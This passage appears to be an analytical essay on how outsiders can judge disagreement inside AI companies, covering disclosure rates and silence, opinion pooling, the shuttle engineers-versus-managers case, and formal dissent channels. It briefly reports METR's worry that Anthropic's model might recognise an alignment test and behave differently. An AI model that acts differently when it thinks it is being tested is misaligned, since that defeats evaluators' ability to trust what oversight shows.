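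| Disclosure rate | Chance that 14 are worried if nobody speaks | If one speaks | If two speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 79% | 98% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 9% | 56% |

If no one speaks out, the likelihood ratio for 14 worried people over 2 is (1 − d)¹², where d is the disclosure rate, because 12 more people must have kept quiet. If exactly one person speaks out, the ratio is seven times larger, because 14 worried people include seven times as many possible speakers as 2 do. One critic is therefore evidence of widespread worry only when the disclosure rate is below about 15%. Above that rate, one critic is evidence against it, because more people would probably have spoken if 14 were worried.

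The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI could have lowered this rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that it fell from 30% to 5%. Complete silence before the dismissals would have almost ruled out widespread worry, but the same silence afterwards would leave a 35% chance of it.

Even then, silence has lowered the probability from 50%. Silence can't raise the probability in this model, although people sometimes reason as if it could. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign of all. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence was at least slight evidence against one. Similarly, someone who treats public criticism as evidence that a company's researchers are worried can't also treat the lack of criticism as evidence that they are worried and afraid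 to speak.

### When employees influence one another

Researchers rarely decide in isolation. Suppose each worried researcher has a 5% chance of speaking unprompted, and once anyone has spoken, each of the other worried researchers has a 50% chance of joining in. Total silence means the same as before, since there was nobody to join. But a lone critic is now strong evidence against 14 researchers being worried, because the other 13 would all have had to decline to join in, which has a 1 in 8,192 chance. The probability that 14 are worried is then about 0.1%, instead of 79%.

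An outsider who hears one critic should find out whether the critic's colleagues had a chance to respond and what they did. Colleagues publicly supported Jacob Coxon, for example, which made his warning much stronger evidence than his resignation alone did.

The number of worried people can also affect the disclosure rate. A researcher may feel safer speaking if she knows that 13 others agree with her, but managers may restrict public comment more tightly if they sense widespread alarm. If the rate were 5% with 2 worried researchers but only 0.7% with 14, silence would be about equally likely in both cases, and the outsider would learn almost nothing from it about how many were worried.

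Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, studied a related problem, in which people are more willing to report a crime if others will too. They found that under some conditions the reports could become almost worthless as evidence. Part of their result comes from the offender choosing whom to harm, which has no obvious counterpart in a disagreement about a model. But people at an AI company may also wait for one another to speak up, so an outsider should be cautious about relying on a count of critics.

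Usually she doesn't know the disclosure rate either. If she thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely, she should average the chance of silence at the two rates. That gives 0.70 if 2 are worried and 0.25 if 14 are, so silence leaves a 26% chance that 14 are worried. Averaging the rates first, to 17.5%, would wrongly give 9%, because it ignores the possibility that worried people at the company rarely speak up. Silence raises the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 74%.

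With the rate this uncertain, hearing from one speaker lowers the probability that 14 are worried only from 50% to 44%. This is discouraging, since a lone critic is often all an outsider has. The outsider would learn more by finding out how freely people at the company can speak than by studying that critic's post.

### Combining several estimates

Insiders sometimes give numbers. Suppose five people at Tarn put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 10% and 25%. An outsider could combine these into one probability with a fixed formula, which is called opinion pooling. Pooling makes sense only if people answered the same question. Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei, for example, answered different ones.

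The simplest formula is the mean, which gives 7.4%. The median, the middle estimate, is 1%. A third option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 2.0%. Calculating it means converting each probability to odds (25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.333), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back to a probability.

| Formula | Pooled estimate | If the lowest were one in a billion | If the highest were 50% |
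|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 0.13% | 2.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The choice of formula could decide whether Tarn releases the model. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 5% would block the release if they used the mean, but approve it if they used either of the other formulas.

The mean is right if exactly one of the five has the correct view and each is equally likely to be that person. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay that defends this method, considers a case where one expert puts a risk at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and you don't know which to trust. The mean of 5.5% gives real weight to the possibility that the more worried expert is right. One person's extreme confidence that all will be well also barely lowers the mean.

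Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the mean can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but is not the best way to use its evidence. When everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, they favour geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. One reason is that the mean can give different results depending on whether new evidence arrives before or after the opinions are combined. Suppose Tarn's five insiders learn of a test result with a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a catastrophe. The outsider gets 21.7% if each insider updates before she takes the mean, but 28.6% if she takes the mean first and then updates it. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.4% either way. They point out that when the order matters, someone could influence the group's figure by choosing when to reveal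 a result.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a bad test result is also evidence about the five people. Those who thought a catastrophe more likely also thought the bad result more likely. If the outsider increases their weights to match, the mean is 28.6% in both orders. The mean's real weakness is that it assumes only one of the five is right, when each may have noticed something the others missed.

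The geometric mean can go badly wrong if anyone is overconfident. If the least worried person at Tarn said one in a billion, the mean would fall from 2.0% to 0.13%, even though people's judgment about a new technology is rarely good enough to justify such a number. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying estimates are, which is useful if people might exaggerate to influence the result, but a drawback if an outlier has discovered something important.

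The geometric mean is a reasonable default for pooling the estimates of colleagues who have read the same reports, once the outsider has checked for absurdly confident estimates. She should still publish the five numbers, because the pooled figure of 2.0% doesn't show that the people at Tarn disagreed. It would be the same if all five had said 2%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When people have different evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their estimates, and any average of those estimates is then too moderate. Neyman gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Their combined answer should still be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because together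 they have then seen two heads.

Treating shared evidence as separate is a much bigger danger for someone studying an AI company. Suppose five safety researchers each put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, then all read the same alarming test report, which has a likelihood ratio of 11 and raises their estimates to 10%. An outsider who counted this as five independent pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds by 11 five times and get 99.9%, when the right answer is 10% because there was only one report.

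Dietrich and List recommend multiplying people's evidence together only when each person's information is private and unrelated to anyone else's. Researchers at one company mostly have information that is partly shared and partly private, since they share test reports but also see things in their own work. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes how the best formula gradually changes, from plain averaging when forecasters have identical information to much more extreme answers as the overlap shrinks. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that real experts also often have similar training or use similar models, which justifies a smaller move away from the starting estimate.

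Forecasters often handle partial overlap by taking the geometric mean of the odds and then moving it further from the starting estimate. Neyman reports that this works well on real questions, and that one study got good results by doubling the distance on a logarithmic scale. But the method requires knowing the starting estimate. For rain, that can be the historical frequency, but AI catastrophes have no such frequency. If Tarn's five insiders all started from 0.1%, doubling the distance turns their 2.0% into 30%, but if they started from 5%, it turns it into 0.8%. Without a defensible starting estimate, an outsider is safer using the geometric mean unadjusted.

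A better-designed survey would ask each person for both an estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, by Palley and Soll, proposes this method and uses the two answers to separate shared information from private information. Journalists almost never ask the second question when they interview insiders.

### Whose estimate should count for more

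So far, each of Tarn's insiders has had equal weight. Unequal weights can change the answer as much as the choice of formula does. Suppose the executives say 0.1% and the safety researchers say 10%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 4.2% if the researchers have four fifths of the weight, and 0.26% if the executives have that share.

An outsider should weigh a person's judgment of risk mainly by whether that person has access to the evidence and can interpret it. Often one person has the access and another has the ability. An executive may receive every incident report but be unable to tell a serious fault from a harmless one. A researcher may understand one model's faults better than anyone but know nothing about the security of the servers it runs on. Because the best judge of whether a model is deceptive may be a poor judge of whether somebody could steal it,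 an outsider should weigh the same person's judgment differently for different dangers.

Motives are harder to account for. Executives gain from optimism about a model they want to sell, and so do researchers who own shares. But a safety team's budget may depend on people taking the danger seriously, and an executive who wants regulation that burdens competitors has some reason to sound alarmed. If an outsider is confident about the direction of someone's bias, she should adjust the estimate instead of only giving it less weight. For example, if she thinks executives' hopes for a release make them understate the risk by a factor of three, she should treat their estimate of 0.1% as about 0.3%. Giving the original figure less weight would still pull her answer towards a number she believes is too low.

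Safety teams attract people who already fear AI, so an outsider can correct for this selection by asking how far their estimates have moved since they joined. Someone who put the risk at 1% when she joined Tarn and now puts it at 10% has increased her odds elevenfold, so she has probably seen something alarming. Someone who put it at 20% when he joined and still does two years later has reported no new evidence on balance, even though his estimate is higher. His answer still has some value, because it shows that his time inside the company has not reassured him.

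This correction also applies to executives, including Anthropic's founders, who were already worried when they started the company. Asking insiders how their views have changed is imperfect, since people misremember what they used to think and may have changed their minds because of public events. But it draws on their knowledge of what happened inside the company, which outsiders lack.

### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

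The US space shuttle is one of the few cases where people inside an organisation gave very different probabilities of disaster and later events tested them. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

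NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of exactly two losses would have been 24%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' figure.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers. Feynman interviewed engineers after the Challenger accident, which may have influenced their estimates. Testing those estimates against the same accident would then count the evidence twice. But NASA lost one more shuttle in the 110 flights after Challenger, and that record alone is more than 300 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

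Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and so keep NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA officials had argued that, because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An AI company's statement that it "will not release" a dangerous model could likewise be a forecast or only a goal.

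Trusting engineers over managers doesn't tell an outsider which estimate to use, because the engineers disagreed with one another. For failures of the shuttle's main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, estimated 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of that was 99% if Rocketdyne's estimate was right, 64% if Marshall's was, and between 7% and 26% if the adviser's was. The record therefore slightly favours the Rocketdyne engineers, who had the strongest commercial reason to be optimistic, though it also fits the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. However, NASA kept improving the engines, so the later flights were not a clean test of the 1986 estimates.

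The engineers' overall figure was also too optimistic for the early flights. A later NASA study put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). By those figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in its first 25 flights, and it lost one. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), another NASA analysis, found that the risk hardly improved over those flights and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes. By the end of the shuttle program, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start.

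These results suggest that choosing the right weights may not solve the problem. The mean of the engineers' 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 200, and the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3,100. No weighted average of the two figures can reach 1 in 10, because both are lower. Everyone inside NASA may have underestimated the risk, and the same could happen inside an AI company.

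One case also can't show how often technical staff are right in such disputes. Suppose an outsider considers two rates, 80% and 50%, equally likely. A single case in which the staff were right raises her confidence in the higher rate only from 50% to 62%. Even that increase is too large if she heard about the case because they were right. Hardly anyone hears about the argument when worried engineers are wrong and the flight lands safely, but a crash that proves them right leads to a public inquiry.

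The comparison with AI is also loose. NASA didn't recruit its engineers from people who already feared rockets, as AI companies have done with some safety researchers. NASA's engineers could also compare the shuttle with earlier rockets. Feynman cites a study of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. AI safety researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The shuttle does show that managers can estimate a risk to be a thousand times lower than their own engineers do, so an outsider should find out whether the official estimate came from the people who did the tests.

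### Should outsiders look only at the evidence?

Some people would ignore opinions and judge a model by published test results, incident reports and arguments. Opinions can be biased, and when people defer to one another, the opinion they share may rest on no evidence. If an outsider could see everything a company's researchers see and understand it as well as they do, she would have little reason to ask what they think.

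An outsider usually can't see all of a company's results, and a researcher's estimate partly reflects results he isn't free to publish, so ignoring it would discard information about them. People can also agree on the facts and disagree about what they mean, as happened with the space shuttle. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the rocket boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong and that nobody understood how much worse it might get. An outsider with no engineering training could have read the measurements and accepted the officials' conclusion.

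The objection is right that the outsider should read the published evidence first. She should then ask what insiders' opinions add to it. If a company publishes a worrying test result and three of its researchers post that it worries them, their posts mostly repeat evidence she already has. A researcher who says he is worried for reasons other than the public tests gives her much more reason to change her mind.

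### Does discounting statements punish candid companies?

A more serious objection is that this method could discourage honesty. If outsiders treat every reassurance as public relations, an honest company gets no more credit than a dishonest one. If every admission makes a company look more dangerous, companies profit most by admitting nothing.

The first worry applies only if outsiders use the same likelihood ratio for every company. They should use a more favourable one for a company that has admitted bad news in the past, because it would have been less likely to offer reassurance if its researchers had been worried. In the earlier example, a reassurance from a company that nearly always gives one left a 49% chance that most researchers were worried, but the same reassurance from a company that usually admits concern left only a 17% chance. A record of candour therefore makes a company's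 reassurances more believable, but a new company will not have one at first, however honest it is.

The silence calculation also answers part of the second worry. Suppose two companies each have 20 safety researchers. At the first, worried people speak up 30% of the time, and one researcher publicly criticises the company. At the second, the rate is 5%, and nobody does. The chance that 14 researchers are worried is 9% at the first company and 35% at the second, so a reader who only counted critics would draw the wrong conclusion about which has more worried staff. This matters when comparing Anthropic, whose staff often discuss extinction in public, with companies whose staff say much less. More critics can still indicate more worry, though. If a second researcher at the first company spoke out, the chance there would rise to 56%.

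Regulators and journalists often don't make this adjustment, so a candid company may still suffer for its honesty. Companies can also imitate candour easily. One that lets its staff write freely about the dangers of AI in general, but not about faults in its own models, will look open while hiding what outsiders most need to know. Outsiders should give the most credit for admissions that hurt the company, such as bad test results for a model it still hopes to sell.

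## Ways to put disagreement on the record

AI companies seldom publish their internal disputes, which is partly why outsiders have to guess how much people at these companies disagree. For decades, some government agencies have had formal ways to record dissent, and AI companies have begun to try a few of their own. These methods differ in who writes the dissent, who reads it and how much of it the public sees.

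| Device | Who writes | Who reads | What the public sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing Professional Opinion at the US nuclear regulator | An employee or contractor | A review panel and a senior manager | The case file, if the author asks and managers agree | Staff fear for their careers |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | An employee | Senior officials, who must reply | Almost nothing for decades | Officials can ignore the message or deny it exists |
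| Dissent in an intelligence estimate | An agency that disagrees | The president, officials and Congress | Whatever officials declassify | The public version leaves it out |
| Internal review of a risk report | A separate team at the company | Executives and colleagues | The review, perhaps with redactions | The reviewers work for the company |
| Staff poll in a safety report | Employees the company picks | The people assessing the model | A summary of the answers | The sample is tiny |
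| Internal reporting line | An employee | Managers or directors | Nothing | Nobody outside knows what happened |
| Outside evaluator's review | An independent organisation | The company and the public | The review | The company controls the evidence |

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft document can file a "non-concurrence" before managers sign it. If the agency has already settled its position, she can file a Differing Professional Opinion.

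Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission directive (NRC, 2023), an employee who files a dissent describes the position she disputes, how serious the danger is and what could happen if the agency ignores her. She can also suggest reviewers. A panel of normally three people, including one from her list, agrees with her on a summary of the issues and examines the evidence. Panel members should have no authority over her and must not consider her motives. They report to a senior manager, who can reject their advice, and she can appeal. A manager can file the dissent on her behalf so that her name stays confidential, but the procedure does not cover fully anonymous dissents.

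Panels sometimes side with the dissenter. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), a panel upheld several objections to how inspectors had assessed a plant in Washington state. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes another case, about running a reactor for 62 days with a broken emergency generator. The panel thought it was unrealistic for the owner to assume that all the remaining emergency equipment would work perfectly.

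Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 Differing Professional Opinions in about ten years, though it makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. It surveyed the 12 people who had filed one and still worked there. All nine who answered said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey missed everyone who had left, including anyone who left because of how managers had treated them.

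Employees who had filed non-concurrences were much less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey in which 75% of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. These figures are self-reported. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general had found that several employees' ratings fell after they filed, but could not show that filing was the cause.

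That finding appears in an internal study of reprisals, which the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Agency staff found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but warned that victims might be afraid to come forward. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, about 15% of employees said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82% of those cited fear of the consequences as a reason.

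A low number of formal dissents doesn't show that people agree. Harrison (2018) noted in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Harrison also found that employees who filed dissents worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them worried mostly about how much time it took.

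In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave the managers much of what they wanted. It cut its target for deciding a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). An AI company would need a similarly fast timetable, since 135 business days is about six months and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra roughly a month after GPT-6 Astra. But the NRC now also ranks each dissent by its safety significance to decide how much effort to spend on it. If the dispute is about how serious a danger is, whoever ranks it has to take a side before the review begins.

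### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The U.S. State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1972, after some of its staff protested against the bombing of Cambodia. The American Foreign Service Association's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* explains that the department wanted to keep dissent out of the press. An employee sends a message about policy to the Policy Planning Staff, and senior officials must respond. The rules forbid retaliation but also keep the messages secret. Under a 1998 version, the department's *2 FAM 070*, anyone who revealed a message's author or contents to unauthorised people could face discipline.

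The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counted 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. The highest yearly count was 33, in 1977, and The Foreign Service Journal (2011) reported a low of two in 2000. A quiet year is hard to interpret. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes a year under Ronald Reagan with only five messages. Many officers said afterward that they were afraid to use the channel, but the head of the Foreign Service thought the decline might be a sign of success.

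Secrecy also makes a dissent easy to deny. The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) describes a message that ten officers sent in March 2025 to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. One signer, Andrea Capellán, told the journal that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. The journal credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries, though another signer conceded that it appeared to have been fruitless.

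### The 2002 dissent on Iraq

US intelligence agencies can print their disagreements in the same document as the majority view. In October 2002 they completed a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment) of Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, called it the authoritative assessment available to members of Congress deciding whether to support a war.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Judgments* (2002) gives the majority view that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade", then refers readers to the alternative view of INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau. In a passage reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment, INR accepted that Iraq might be pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, but thought that its known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was. The two sides disagreed about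 how confident to be, and readers of the full estimate could see both views.

A week before Congress was due to vote, the CIA released an unclassified version to the public. A Senate committee later found that this version had omitted key dissents and overstated what the agencies knew, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported.

The dissent had limited effect even on people who could read it. According to the National Journal, President George W. Bush learned from a one-page summary that the State and Energy departments thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for conventional weapons, not a nuclear bomb. But CBS News relayed a report that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* says that some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's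 own weapons declaration, left out INR's dissent.

After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. INR had been right to doubt that it had, although it shared the other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. An AI company could repeat the CIA's mistake by recording its safety team's dissent in full in a confidential report but leaving it out of the public summary.

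### Reviews and polls at AI companies

Anthropic came closer to publishing both sides in October 2025, with its pilot report on the risk that its models would take harmful actions on their own. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, and the outside evaluator METR both reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews beside it. The people who wrote the report largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern. They thought they could have settled some disagreements with more time, but they published without waiting for consensus. This helped outsiders see who disagreed, which they could not have seen in a text negotiated until everyone agreed.

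However, the reviewers could not have delayed a release. Anthropic (2025) said that its scaling policy did not yet depend on such a report for Claude Opus 4. In early 2026 it prepared another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, this time to comply with the policy. But it planned to publish that report only after launching the model, so customers would already be using the model when readers saw any criticism.

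METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, but objected to its reasoning in several places. METR's main objection concerned the alignment tests, which it feared were less sensitive than Anthropic assumed because the model might recognise a test and behave differently. METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, as well as a draft of the stress-testing team's own review. For the 2025 report, METR (2025) had also interviewed key employees. Such interviews could help an evaluator learn of disagreements that staff may not publish. But Anthropic still decided what METR saw and could choose another evaluator next time.

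The stress-testing team sees more than METR does because it works inside the company every day. Its members also have more to lose by offending the people whose work they review. Publishing both reviews lets readers check whether the insiders missed or softened something the outsiders found.

Anthropic also polled staff to help decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only AI researcher, which would have moved the model to a higher safety level. According to SmarterX, the decision depended on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do this. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, there would have been a 5% chance of getting no dissenters if 17% of all staff disagreed. Like Anthropic's staff survey in August 2026, the poll was about what AI could do, not how dangerous it was.

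Outsiders can't see the reports employees make through internal channels. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report catastrophic dangers internally and anonymously, and to tell directors about the reports at least quarterly. This could help a board that otherwise hears only from the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors complained in 2023. Companies could publish the number of reports, but it would be as hard to interpret as the NRC's count of dissents.

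### What a useful staff survey would need

Formal dissents show that some people disagree, but not how many. A staff survey could show how many if someone independent ran it. The American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) shows one reason for independence. When the US government discontinued its own workforce survey, the association, which represents diplomats, could still run one. But the association also campaigns for its members, so it has a stake in the results. An AI company's critics would have a stake too, and would be no better suited to run the survey than its managers. A university or polling firm with no stake would be more credible, especially if it had the right to publish whatever it found.

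It should also publish the response rate. *U.S. Foreign Service at the Breaking Point* (Shinn, 2025) reports that about a third of the association's active-duty members answered its survey, and 98% of those reported poor morale. If everyone who didn't answer had good morale, the true share with poor morale would be only 33%. If none of them did, it would be 99%. The NRC's surveys of its whole staff typically had a response rate of nearly 80%, which makes the possible range much narrower. At an 80% response rate, if 30% of respondents held some view, the true share would be between 24% and 44%.

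Results need to be broken down by role, since a company's salespeople and safety researchers know different things. But reporting results for small groups can threaten anonymity. When the NRC released its study of reprisals, it blacked out the answers of people who had filed Differing Professional Opinions. Lochbaum (2018) obtained the hidden page from a confidential source and published it in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Every answer in the 2016 results was either 0% or 100%, and he could not tell whether the answers came from several people or just one.

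If 100% of a group gives the same answer, anyone who knows who took part also knows what each person said, although Lochbaum argued that the figures identified nobody. A survey of an AI company could avoid revealing individual answers by merging groups of fewer than ten and reporting near-unanimous results only as "more than 90%". The results for the seven directors of a company like Tarn would then not be reported separately, but directors can reasonably be expected to state their views openly.

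The questions should separate credence from risk tolerance and ask about one particular decision. For a model that Tarn is about to release, they might be:

- What is the probability that this model contributes to an event that kills at least 1,000 people within a year of release?
- What would the probability of such an event be if Tarn held the model back and its rivals carried on?
- What is the highest probability of such an event at which you would still approve the release?
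- Have you told a manager what you think, and have you said it in public?

Suppose 20% of Tarn's researchers opposed a release in March and 40% opposed one in September. If their typical estimate of the risk had risen from 0.5% to 2%, they had probably seen something alarming. If that estimate had stayed at 0.5% but the highest risk they would accept had fallen from 1% to 0.3%, further tests might not reassure them.

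The last question would help outsiders interpret silence. If 40 respondents were worried and two had said so in public, the disclosure rate would be 5%. Outsiders would no longer have to guess this rate, which is one of the most important numbers in their calculations.

Repeating the survey would show whether anything had changed. In 1998, only 45% of NRC employees thought it was safe to speak up at the agency. By 2015 the figure was 77%, though it had not changed significantly since 2009. At a fast-growing AI company, the administrator should also give each respondent a private code, to distinguish employees who changed their minds from new staff who never agreed.

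### Objections to publishing dissent

Company lawyers will worry that published dissent could become evidence in lawsuits. That worry is weak when investors sue, since *Omnicare* gives companies a reason to disclose serious disagreement about opinions in a prospectus. It is more serious when a model injures people in the way a dissenter described, because they could cite her review to show that the company had a warning. Keeping the review private gives only partial protection, because a court can order the company to hand it over. But a company that never asks for written dissent has nothing to hand over, so voluntary publication could leave the most open companies with the most legal risk.

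Publication could also make people more guarded. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* reports that officials have defended the channel's confidentiality as a way to allow internal discussion. Yet officers in the Reagan years feared the channel despite its confidentiality. Harrison's comparison of agencies reports that the US Food and Drug Administration got better survey results after it made differing opinions much more visible, which is some evidence for openness. But he gives no figures, and other changes could have contributed. The NRC lets dissenters request publication, which seems a reasonable compromise, although the public will then see mostly the dissents of bolder employees.

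Security is a good reason to remove technical details, but seldom to hide that people disagree. Tenet (2002), in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, wrote that the CIA had to balance open debate against protecting its sources and methods. INR's opinion that the evidence was inadequate revealed no sources or methods. The White House released excerpts of the estimate in July 2003, and a copy published by the Parliament of Australia shows that they pointed readers to INR's view, though some of the secrets mattered less once the Iraqi government had fallen. Anthropic says it redacts risk reports because of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR read the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, a check that readers of the CIA's public paper did not have.

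Finally, a company could stage dissent by publishing mild criticism from people it pays. METR's 2026 review is some evidence against this at Anthropic, because METR criticised the tests behind the report's conclusions. But Anthropic invited the review and knew it would not delay the launch. A published dissent would be much harder to dismiss as staged if it persuaded the company to hold back a model it was ready to sell.
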